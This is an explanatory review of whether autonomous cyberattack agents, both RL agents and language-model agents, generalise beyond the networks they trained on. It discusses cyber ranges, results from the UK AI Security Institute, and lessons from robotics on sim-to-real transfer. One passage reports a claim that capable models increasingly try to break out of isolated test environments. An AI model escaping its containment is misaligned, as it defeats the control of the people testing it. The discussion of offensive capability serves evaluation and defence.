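# Does training in specific environments limit autonomous cyberattack agents?

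## Training environments, test networks and the two gaps between them

An autonomous cyberattack agent is a program that attacks computer networks, choosing each step itself. Researchers build such agents mostly for penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises an attack on its own systems to find their weak points. Many of these agents learn by repeatedly attacking a model of a network, often for millions of steps, and training reinforces the behaviour that succeeded.

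Training in a specific environment can produce an agent that handles one network very well and most others badly. The agent may come to rely on how that network is divided into subnets, which services its machines run and where the vulnerabilities are. Saika, Du and Piplai note in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) that performance drops sharply when those details change.

That is a problem for anyone who has to judge how dangerous an agent is, because the judgement usually rests on test scores. An environment is the system an agent acts in during training or testing, with its rules, observations and rewards. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its attacks in its training environment. That score is weak evidence that it could harm an unfamiliar hospital network if the agent works only where it trained, but it is a reason for concern if the agent's skill carries over. The question is whether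 training in specific environments limits what these agents can do, or only what we can conclude from their scores.

### How an agent learns to attack

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program through trial and error instead of worked examples. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account, written with network defence in mind. The network's state is which machines exist, what they run and who controls them at a given moment. When the agent takes an action, such as scanning a machine, the state may change, and the environment returns an observation (the information the agent gets to see) and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one run from a starting state until the agent reaches its goal or runs out of steps, after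 which the environment resets.

Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total of future rewards as large as possible. After step *t* that total is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The designer picks the rewards. Hicks and colleagues give a typical scheme for a defending agent: minus 2 when a machine falls to the attacker, minus 1 for restoring a machine, plus 0.1 for leaving things alone. For attackers, the simulator that Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) present in *NASimEmu* charges a little for every step and pays out only when the agent gains privileged access to a machine holding sensitive data.

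That sum covers only the training environment. If the agent trains on only one network, a policy that has memorised that network's quirks can score as well as one with general skill, and training would not favour either one.

The attacker's narrow view further encourages memorising. A defender may have sensors, logs and alerts from across the network, but an attacker typically starts out seeing almost nothing and learns more from the output of its own commands (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023, *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents*). *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of attacker in NetSecGame, a simulated network that also shows the agent only what it has discovered so far at each step. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

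Much of an attack on an unfamiliar network consists of discovering hidden facts about it. If an agent has already attacked the same network ten thousand times and those facts never change, its policy can memorize them and skip the discovery. Janisch and colleagues guard against one form of this, the memorization of fixed addresses, by having their simulator shuffle the labels of machines and subnets at the start of every episode.

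### From simulated networks to live ones

The places where an agent can train or take a test form a rough ladder of realism.

The simulated network is the lowest level, a software model in which actions change recorded states and no real machine runs. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) explains that CybORG, a widely used training environment for defenders, represents the system's condition as variables in software objects. Exploits in such simulators succeed or fail by rule. In NASimEmu's simulator, an exploit works if the matching service is running, although a real service might have a patch or an unusual configuration that blocks it. Li and colleagues observe that many simulators also combine the various techniques for moving from one machine to the next into a single action. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) report in *NASimJax* that their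 own simulator omits the timing of exploits, detection, any response from defenders, the attacker's efforts to keep its access, and data theft. This leaves a large and difficult puzzle about which machines can reach which others and which must be compromised first, but that is only part of attacking a network.

An emulated network consists of virtual machines, which are computers that exist as software but run real operating systems and services. Commands do what they would do on physical machines, and they can also fail as they would there. When Janisch and colleagues ran an agent on an emulated network, connections sometimes failed and exploits sometimes misfired for no obvious reason. Emulated networks usually have no staff at work and no security team to notice suspicious activity.

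A cyber range is an isolated network for training or testing attack and defence. Some ranges are simulated, as Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, but researchers prefer emulated ones for high-stakes experiments, despite the extra computing and set-up work. Ranges can also simulate some of the people missing from other training environments. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested defending agents on a range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Their network had 37 virtual machines, monitoring software that raised alerts, and simulated users doing office tasks while an automated attacker worked for two hours. That is large for this research, since every earlier study they found that trained and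 tested RL defenders on realistic networks used fewer than ten machines.

The top rung is a live network, one that an organisation uses. It has everything the lower rungs leave out, and it keeps changing as people add and remove machines, accounts and services. No one can reset it after a failed episode.

In papers on attack agents, the "real" network in a "sim-to-real" test is often an emulated one. Li and colleagues put "real" in quotation marks when they describe their test, and Saika and colleagues call emulation a real-world proxy. Success on an emulated network is evidence about real software, but much weaker evidence about a working organisation with defenders.

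### Why training happens at the cheap end

RL needs an enormous amount of practice, and practice on real software is slow. Li and colleagues compared training times on emulated and simulated versions of a nine-machine network. With DQN, a standard RL algorithm, training took nine days on the emulated network and about 17 minutes on the simulated one. With PPO, another standard algorithm, it took 12 days versus 26 minutes. Simulation was several hundred times faster in both cases. However, Li and colleagues generated the simulator from a log of 157,000 agent actions on the emulated network, so they had to run the emulated network first.

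Other simulators are even faster. NASimJax runs thousands of simulated networks in parallel on a graphics processor and has reached four million steps a second. Simon and colleagues trained agents on 40-machine networks for a billion steps, which would take nearly 32 years at one action a second.

Safety is another reason not to train agents on production systems. An RL agent learns partly by making mistakes, and no organisation wants thousands of them on systems it depends on, such as payroll. For this reason, Saika and colleagues consider training on production infrastructure unsafe, even when the organisation wants the finished agent for its own security testing.

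One drawback of simulators is that they have quirks of their own, which Hicks and colleagues call artefacts. They warn that an agent that learns from these artefacts may do very well in the simulator but behave poorly and unpredictably outside it.

### The unseen-network gap and the sim-to-real gap

A trained agent can disappoint because the network is new to it, or because the network is no longer simulated. These are different failures.

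The *unseen-network gap* is the drop in success between an agent's training networks and new networks of the same medium, for example when both are simulated:

unseen-network gap = success rate on training networks − success rate on new networks

The *sim-to-real gap* is the drop in success when an agent moves from a simulated network to a more real medium, either emulated or live:

sim-to-real gap = success rate in simulation − success rate in the more real medium

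To measure either gap separately, a tester changes one factor and keeps the other fixed. For example, if an agent trains on a set of simulated networks, testers could score it on those networks, on simulated networks it did not train on, and on emulated versions of both sets.

| Success rate (invented figures) | Networks seen in training | Unseen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 60% |
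| Emulated | 70% | 35% |

The agent scores 90% in simulation on the networks it trained on. The unseen-network gap in simulation is 30 points, and the sim-to-real gap on the training networks is 20 points. On unseen emulated networks, the agent scores 35%, a drop of 55 points, which is 5 points more than the sum of the two gaps.

The mismatch arises because the size of each gap depends on where the tester measures it. The unseen-network gap is 30 points on simulated networks but 35 on emulated ones, and the sim-to-real gap is 20 points on familiar networks but 25 on unseen ones. Drops measured in sequence (30 then 25, or 20 then 35) do add up to the total, but measuring them requires the bottom-right score, for unseen emulated networks, which is the one people most want to predict. The extra loss might occur because an agent whose exploit misfires may know another way into a familiar network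 but not into a strange one. The combined drop could also be smaller than the sum of the separate gaps, because an agent that already fails on a new layout has less left to lose when exploits become unreliable.

The unseen-network problem can appear even when training and testing use the same medium, as a study of defensive software shows. Hürten and colleagues trained a neural network to spot malicious traffic on an emulated network. On traffic like its training data, it scored 0.88 on F1, a measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Detection collapsed on traffic from the same emulated set-up with a different mix of protocols. They say even minor changes are enough to cause this, but this change seems more than minor, since the share of one protocol, UDP, rose from 20% to 90%. Because the training and test data both came from emulation, a sim-to-real gap can't explain the failure.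 The result is for a traffic classifier, though, not an attack agent.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a single generalisation gap, training performance minus test performance, and treats sim-to-real as one instance of it. That is mathematically fair, since both gaps are differences of the same form, but Janisch and colleagues keep them separate, which is more useful for evaluating attack agents. They criticise simulators for being too abstract for agents trained in them to run on real systems, and they separately criticise the common practice of training and testing on the same fixed network. Nyberg and colleagues call this practice "singleton" testing. It can show whether a policy has solved its problem, but not how the policy responds when the problem changes. Moving a singleton test from a simulator onto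 virtual machines makes it more realistic but still does not measure the unseen-network gap.

Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. They use the term for the mismatch between an environment and the real system, which causes the drop in success defined above. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network's machines, users and opponents and real ones. The modelling gap comes from the way designers turn a network problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. For instance, a simulator might give a defending agent a flag stating that a machine is compromised, which no real monitoring tool can reliably supply. An agent that relies on the flag will fail outside the simulator even if the simulated network is otherwise perfect.

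A small gap doesn't mean an agent is skilled, either. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that acts at random does equally badly everywhere, so its gap is about zero. Any report of a gap therefore needs to include the success rates.

Test results also depend on what the agent may do before it is scored. A held-out network is one that the developers keep out of training and use only for testing. Zero-shot transfer is performance in a new environment with no further training there. In test-time adaptation, the agent first learns further in the test environment. Methods that rely on it usually get several practice episodes, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes them from zero-shot methods on that basis. An agent that remembers what it found earlier in an attack and adjusts its actions can still count as zero-shot if it had no practice runs on that network.

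### Two kinds of agent

Most of the ideas so far come from work on specialised RL agents, which learn their attack policy mainly by reinforcement learning in a cyber environment. These agents start with almost no knowledge. Those in Li and colleagues' experiment began with no information about the network or what their actions did. The agents can also be tiny. One model that Janisch and colleagues trained has fewer than 5,000 adjustable parameters. All of such an agent's knowledge about attacking networks comes from its training environment, so a narrow environment is a serious handicap.

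A language-model agent is a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that acts through software tools. The model learns from a vast body of text during pretraining and applies that knowledge to networks it has never attacked. Saika and colleagues compare these agents with RL agents, which they call "controllable but brittle". They say language models can reason about new attack scenarios without retraining for each one, but they see reliability as a weakness, since a model may carry out several steps of an authorised test and then refuse to continue.

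A language model needs a scaffold to attack anything. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The language-model agents that Ondřej and colleagues tested used a ReAct-style scaffold, which prompts the model to reason in writing between actions. A test score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a different scaffold might raise or lower the same model's score.

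The two kinds of agent can overlap, because a language model may also have had reinforcement learning on cyber tasks after pretraining. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, one of its older coding models, to identify software vulnerabilities, according to the trade news site SecurityBrief Asia. Such training need not involve reinforcement learning or whole networks, but it makes it harder to say what counts as "unseen". The developers of a specialised RL agent can list every network it trained on, whereas an equivalent list for a language model would have to include its pretraining text and any later cyber tasks.

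## Four answers to the question

Researchers, government agencies and security companies have given four main answers to whether training in specific environments limits attack agents. Some say it does. Others blame narrow training and expect better environments to fix the problem. A third answer is that general-purpose language models largely avoid the problem, and a fourth is that the question can't be settled by experiments on test networks. Few of these sources addressed this exact question, so some of the conclusions go a step beyond what any one of them has written.

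### The limit is real

Ondřej and colleagues warn that an attacker's policy can learn a routine such as always moving on through a particular address, even though what matters is the role of the machine at that address and what it can reach. They compare this to a robot that trains in a red room with red fruit and then fails in a blue room with orange fruit.

Some shortcuts of this kind are hard to avoid. The 11-machine network they used in NetSecGame has, by their estimate, about 780 quadrillion possible states. An agent can't learn the right move for each one, so it has to treat similar states alike. If it judges similarity mainly by addresses, it can treat two states that require the same move as very different after the network's addresses change.

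The next premise is that networks differ and keep changing. Organisations routinely change machines' addresses, split networks into new segments and reconfigure them, which is why Ondřej and colleagues say that brittleness "limits the practical value of cyber agents". A changed address is the mildest of these differences. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that two machines with the same vulnerability may run different operating systems, expose the vulnerable product on different ports and differ in which other ports are open. An agent that relies on one of those details may miss a vulnerability it has exploited many times.

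Simon and colleagues argue that the nature of penetration testing makes generalisation "the central deployment obstacle". It combines long sequences of decisions, rare and late rewards, and a huge number of possible actions, and success depends heavily on the structure of the particular network. The length of the sequence alone can greatly reduce an agent's success rate on a new network. If an attack needs ten steps, each has an independent 90% chance of still working, and the agent can't recover from a failed step, the whole attack works 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%.

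On this view, an agent's score on its training networks greatly overstates what it could do on other networks. The claim applies to agents as researchers have usually trained them, and neither research group treats the limit as permanent. Ondřej and colleagues think robust transfer probably requires policies that don't depend on specific addresses or that can adapt quickly at test time. Simon and colleagues built NASimJax to study whether more varied training networks help.

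### Narrow training causes the limit

Zhou and colleagues agree that the limit exists, and say that even a slight change to the environment can make retraining necessary. They attribute this to RL algorithms' tendency to overfit, or learn the quirks of their training environments, and to too little variety in those environments. If this explanation is right, much of the limit comes from the choice of training environments, which developers can change.

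Simon and colleagues put the case for variety in mathematical form. Training usually maximises the expected total reward, G, on one network. They maximise its average over many:

average, over networks *c* drawn from *p*, of (expected G on network *c*)

Here *p* is a probability distribution over possible networks. Training on one fixed network is the special case where *p* gives that network probability 1. If *p* covers many layouts, memorising one of them brings little reward, so training favours behaviour that works on most of them.

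Janisch and colleagues had already taken this approach in NASimEmu, training agents on several scenarios. Zhou and colleagues built a system called GAP around domain randomization, a technique from robotics in which developers vary a simulator's details so widely that "the real world may appear to the agent as just another variation".

A good average over *p* doesn't show how well an agent will do on networks that *p* leaves out, and Zhou and colleagues call real environments "unpredictably diverse". The NASimJax generator, for example, puts at least one vulnerable service and one vulnerable process on every sensitive machine so that each network has a solution. Sensitive machines in a well-defended organisation may not have both. Zhou and colleagues also set fairly modest goals for GAP. They aim for zero-shot transfer only where the new machine has the same vulnerabilities as the training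 environment, and they expect the agent to need some further learning on the new machine if the vulnerabilities differ.

Another group prioritises making the simulator faithful to the network. Li and colleagues ran their comparison of emulated and simulated training in CyGIL (Cyber Gym for Intelligent Learning), which generates its simulator from records of an emulated network. Agents therefore practise with the same actions they will have on the network itself. For that reason, *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes agents trained in the simulator as "directly deployable".

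This argument addresses the sim-to-real gap but not the unseen-network gap, because an agent trained on a perfect copy of one network has still seen only that network. *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), by CyGIL's developers, treats changed networks as a separate problem. It tries to solve that problem by altering how the agent represents what it observes, and calls the approach "still experimental".

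Simon and colleagues favour variety, and ask for structural diversity "rather than merely surface-level realism". Developers could pursue both variety and realism, but at CyGIL's level of faithfulness this would take a lot of resources, because each simulator has to be copied from an emulated network.

### Language models largely escape the limit

One premise is that language models have broad knowledge from pretraining, which specialised RL agents lack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND. The agents solved a set of hacking challenges from prompts "lacking any meaningful cyber knowledge", with only a little human help when programs stalled, so the knowledge had to come mostly from the models.

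The other premise is that these models investigate a network when they reach it, so they don't need to have seen it before. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. It built a cyber range called Zero Energy, which imitates a well-defended company and has no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards off, solved it in every completed run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they found attack paths "that we did not intentionally place".

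Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI as saying that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. An agent that works this way can correct wrong assumptions about a network and recover when a step fails. The ten-step calculation above was based on an agent that could do neither.

The models are also very unlikely to have memorised the range. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that the models beat it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

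The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, applies the argument to live networks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models would breach some British organisations' networks, especially where they don't meet official security standards. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC itself writes that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

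These premises imply that the particular networks in a language model's training matter little. That conclusion is an inference, because AISI and the NCSC were writing about what the models can do, not about how training produced those abilities.

One objection to this view is that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol is also a general-purpose model, yet it failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so breadth of knowledge isn't enough. Another is that a new network can contain familiar parts. Zero Energy ran Windows systems of a kind that public documentation covers at length, and the models may have practised on similar systems after pretraining. A defender of this view can reply that most organisations also run familiar software, so knowing it well is a skill that carries over to other networks.

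### Test networks cannot settle the matter

Sperisen and colleagues think that tests on passive, vulnerable systems are outdated. They say useful assessments "likely need to include active defenders" who can detect and counter an attack. They add that AI may be helping defenders as well as attackers, and a test without defenders doesn't account for that help.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that we are "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so Slater has a commercial interest in saying that public tests fall short.

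AISI has no such interest, but it says similar things about its own work. When it tested an earlier model in April 2026, AISI said its ranges differed from real environments in ways that "make them easier targets". Zero Energy was much better defended, but Zorz notes that it still had no security team, cloud identity services, real users or old systems of the kind that working organisations accumulate. KBY Technologies reports that, according to AISI, the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network.

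The argument is that test networks lack some or all of the defenders, users and clutter that affect whether an attack succeeds, so we can't use a test score to predict how an agent would do against a working organisation.

These omissions could make a range score too high or too low as an estimate of success against a given organisation. Defenders make attacks harder, but users who can be deceived and old, unpatched machines probably make them easier. The NCSC lists taking legacy systems offline as one of its three priorities. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", and better scaffolds or bigger budgets could raise the scores.

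The claim that no test network could ever settle the matter, taken literally, goes further than RAND or Slater, who both want better tests. Sperisen and colleagues want tests to include defenders, though they accept that such tests cost far more and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are. Slater wants longer attacks, measures of effort and cost, and environments that resemble production systems. Clutter may be the hardest to reproduce, because it builds up over years and differs between organisations. Slater also sees a problem with isolating the test environments, because capable models increasingly try to break out of them.

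### Which answers can be true together

Training in specific environments can limit specialised RL agents but matter little for language models. Ondřej and colleagues report both results in a single study. Policies that depended on addresses failed when the addresses changed. Language-model agents did best on the new network, though they needed more computing and sometimes got stuck repeating actions or attempting invalid ones. People who disagree about whether attack agents transfer well may therefore just be talking about different agents.

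One can also consistently believe, as Simon and colleagues do, that today's RL agents are brittle and that narrow training made them so. The disagreement is over how much of the brittleness would remain after better training, and across how wide a range of networks.

The distinction between varied training and general-purpose models is not entirely clear, because pretraining is itself extremely varied and developers may add practice on many cyber tasks afterwards. Supporters of varied training could therefore cite the success on Zero Energy as evidence for their view. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what cyber training each model had and how it would have performed without that training.

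Doubts about test networks are compatible with any of the other answers, since they concern the evidence rather than the agents. But they weaken optimistic claims about transfer more than pessimistic ones. An agent that fails on a new, undefended simulated network is unlikely to do well against a defended organisation, while success on such a network is much weaker evidence of how the agent would do against one.

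### Where they disagree

Five points remain in dispute:

1. **Whether robotics is a fair guide.** Ondřej and colleagues borrow an analogy from robotics and Zhou and colleagues borrow a training method. But Zhou and colleagues also point out that a penetration-testing agent reads text from scanning tools. A developer can recolour a simulated room at random and still have a plausible room, whereas random changes to a scan result can turn it into nonsense.
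2. **Whether policies survive a new network.** This is the unseen-network gap. Everyone here expects a policy to do badly if it trained on one fixed network. They differ on how far variety in training can close the gap, and on whether it helps only with networks much like those in training.
3. **Whether policies survive a more real medium.** This is the sim-to-real gap. CyGIL's developers expect a policy to carry over if its simulator closely mirrors the target. Simon and colleagues put less weight on surface realism.
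4. **Whether language models escape the problem.** They may do well on new networks because they can investigate any network, or because the networks so far have resembled things they already knew.
5. **Whether success on a range predicts success on live networks.** The NCSC thinks some UK networks are probably vulnerable to the latest models, but says the Zero Energy results aren't "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". Attackers are already using AI agents against working organisations. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen such attacks increase since September 2026. However, the agency says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", so these attacks say little about whether an agent that can beat a hardened range could also beat a hardened company.

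## What robots trained in simulation show about transfer

Robotics researchers have much more experience than cybersecurity researchers in moving trained policies from simulators to the real world. Nack and Bastian (2024) wrote in *Navigating Challenges and Opportunities in the Cyber Domain With Sim2real Techniques* that methods for doing this had succeeded in robotics and autonomous driving but remained "largely unexplored" in the cyber domain. Much of the evidence on how large a sim-to-real gap can be, and what narrows it, therefore comes from robots. Whether that evidence applies to attack agents depends on whether they would fail for the same reasons robots do.

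### Why a simulated policy fails on a robot

A physics simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it will move. To do this quickly, it treats bodies as perfectly rigid and reduces the contact between surfaces to a few simple rules. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) catalogues these simplifications and the failures they cause.

Inaccurate friction is a common reason that policies trained in simulation fail on real robots. If simulated surfaces grip better than real ones, a policy can learn to hold a cup too lightly, and the cup slips out of the real hand. Delays are another common cause. Simulated motors usually respond at once, but real ones take time to build up force, and the electronics between the policy and the motor add more delay. Corrections then arrive late, and the robot may jerk or become unstable. Simulated sensor errors are also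 too simple. Many simulators add random errors of a fixed typical size, whereas a real depth camera's errors change with the distance and type of surface in view.

Engineers can measure the robot and correct the simulator, but some quantities are hard to tell apart. When a robot pushes a block across a table, for example, many combinations of mass and friction could produce the same recorded resistance.

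Reinforcement learning makes these errors worse because it finds whatever earns reward, including behaviour that only works because the simulator is wrong. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which simulated creatures were supposed to evolve ways of moving around. Some evolved to be tall and fell over, which covered ground without walking.

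Aljalbout and colleagues say that nobody can eliminate the differences between a simulator and the world, but that a policy that tolerates those differences can still do well.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization, which Zhou and colleagues borrowed for GAP, is one way to get a tolerant policy. For each training run, software randomly sets uncertain quantities such as friction, mass, delay, lighting and camera position. The designer only needs a range that probably contains the true friction.

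The objective is the same average that Simon and colleagues use for networks, except that *c* stands for a set of simulator settings. A policy can do well on that average by always using a cautious, firm grip. A policy with memory might instead estimate how slippery the object is from what has happened so far and adjust its grip.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to locate a simple shape, such as a cone or a cube, on a table from a single camera image. The training images were crude, unrealistic computer renderings with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions, and up to ten other objects on the table.

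On 480 real photographs, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. That was accurate enough for a robot using the networks to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts in cluttered scenes. Conventional software planned the arm's movements, so the result shows only that vision learned in simulation can transfer.

Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomization to see which mattered. Accuracy dropped a lot when they used fewer than 1,000 different textures. When they left the extra objects out of training, the average error on real scenes with extra objects rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Training with random colours and lights had not prepared the network for a kind of difference that was missing from its training.

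### A robot hand and a racing drone

Two years later, OpenAI applied randomization to movement as well as vision, using a five-fingered robot hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), which starts with a single simulator and widens the range of each setting as the policy improves.

The first test was an easier task, turning a block to a series of requested positions without dropping it. A perfect run was 50 successes in a row. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

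| How the policy trained | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people, about two weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, about two weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies had the same training time and settings apart from the randomization. The hand-tuned policy scored slightly higher in the simulator, but the ADR policy did about five times as well on the real hand. Although ten trials is a small sample, the difference is well outside the margins of error that Akkaya and colleagues report.

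The simulated test helps explain the mismatch. The hand-tuned policy scored 42.5 on essentially the same ranges it had trained on, while the ADR policy had never trained on that set of ranges. An evaluator who saw only the simulator scores would have picked the wrong policy.

Another comparison shows that successful transfer can be fragile. In earlier work, the team's policy averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. The same policy averaged only 4.0 when they ran it again after modifying the hand, for example by extending the rubber on its fingertips. Akkaya and colleagues presume that changes to the physical set-up and the simulation caused the drop.

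The Rubik's Cube was much harder. Existing software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and the policy had to carry them out. Using a cube with sensors that measured how far each face had turned, the best policy made half the moves needed to solve a fully scrambled cube in six of ten trials, and all of them in two. Using cameras alone, it made half the moves in two trials and all of them in none.

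The policy could also make progress when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together, neither of which had happened in training. They didn't measure how much these changes reduced its performance. They found signs that the policy was using its memory to learn how the cube behaved during a trial, which still counts as zero-shot transfer.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, instead made their simulator match one place. Their drone, Swift, raced on a 75-metre circuit with seven gates. A policy trained in simulation first flew the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. The team used the recordings to model the simulator's errors in sensing and movement, added those models to the simulator, and trained the policy further.

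Three human champions then practised on the track for a week and raced against Swift, which won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. This is an impressive result for sim-to-real transfer, but the drone raced on the same track that had supplied its data, so the races don't show how its performance would differ on an unseen track. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the system can fail if the track looks different, for instance because the lighting has changed. According to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon said in a commentary published with the paper that such a system would have to cope with wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other drones to win in any racing environment.

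### Where transfer works now

Transfer from simulation to real robots has since succeeded most clearly in walking and flying. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reviews 232 works up to November 2026. In one, a four-legged robot walked on real ground after about 20 minutes of training with thousands of simulated copies. A humanoid trained in varied simulations walked outdoors with no further training.

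Some newer work tests transfer to unfamiliar bodies as well as from simulation to reality. Ai and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies on about 1,000 different simulated bodies, then ran them on two commercial robots that were not in the training set. Eschmann and colleagues (2026) trained a single flight controller that adapts to physically different drones. This is closer to the transfer an attack agent would need, since a new organisation's network is both unfamiliar and real.

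Vision-based skills now transfer fairly well too, although they often lose some performance. Qureshi and colleagues (2025) built simulated scenes from images of real ones and trained robot arms in them. The arms succeeded 86% of the time in the real world without further training, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

Transfer is still difficult for tasks that involve touch or soft materials. Cloth can fold in countless ways, and camera images don't show how stretchy it is. In a 2018 experiment by Matas and colleagues, a policy trained in randomized simulations succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task but only 40% of the time at diagonal folding. He and Xu still call soft objects the area with the widest gap between simulation and reality. In the cloth studies they compare, increasing randomization helped least, and transferring something other than a complete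 policy, such as a single well-chosen movement, helped more.

Randomization isn't always enough for walking either. Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that a four-legged robot's policy transferred only after they improved the simulated motors. He and Xu conclude that variety helps most when it matches how the target varies, and that more examples of the same thing add less.

Many teams now combine simulated and real data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method of training on both that raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. It also warns that success in conditions that engineers calibrated the system for "does not guarantee transfer to untested environments".

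Robotics may be a less settled precedent than its best demonstrations suggest. He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers. In 145 cases, the experiment isolated the effect of what was transferred, but only 15 papers also reported how much the results varied between trials or training runs. They found no comparison that an independent group had repeated. However, one person did most of the grading, and the papers aren't a representative sample.

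### Can a simulator rank policies correctly?

A simulator whose scores are too high could still be useful if the policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. Kadian and colleagues designed an experiment to test this.

Researchers tested a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a given point in a room, using its camera to avoid cardboard obstacles. They scanned the room in three layouts and built a simulated copy of each. Nine policies, none trained in the room, each drove five routes per layout, three times in the real room and three times in the copy, for a total of 810 runs. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

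They then calculated what they call the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC):

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

where sᵢ is policy *i*'s score in simulation, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the policies. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value near 1 means that real scores rise in step with simulated ones, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores are almost no guide.

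With the settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and on the robot (the SRCC) was 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation was higher, at 0.603, for a score that also accounts for how direct the route was, but the simulator still put nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

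The main reason was how the simulator handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the surface, as characters do in many video games, whereas the real robot stops when it hits something. Policies learned to use the sliding to cut corners, sometimes taking routes that appeared to pass through walls.

Kadian and colleagues tried switching sliding off and varying the amount of random error in the robot's simulated movements. The best setting had no sliding and, surprisingly, no movement error, perhaps because their model of that error didn't match the real robot. The SRCC rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and the number of misordered pairs fell from nine to five. The route scores of three of the policies show what changed:

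| Policy | Original simulator | Adjusted simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, trained without sliding | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Depth estimated from colour images, trained without sliding | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Depth estimated from colour images, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The policy trained with sliding ranked second in the original simulator. The adjusted simulator correctly ranked it third, despite underestimating all three scores by 0.04 to 0.14.

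The improvement may look larger than it would be elsewhere, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best settings using the same nine policies and the same room they used to measure it. Pearson correlation also doesn't directly test ranking, as *SimFoundry* (2026) points out. Spearman correlation does, because it compares only the order of the policies. But *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that Spearman correlation ignores how far apart the misordered policies are in real-world performance.

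Both papers therefore also use a measure called mean maximum rank violation. When the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the size of the mistake is the difference between their real scores. The measure takes the largest mistake involving each policy and averages these across all policies. Zero means the simulator made no ranking mistakes.

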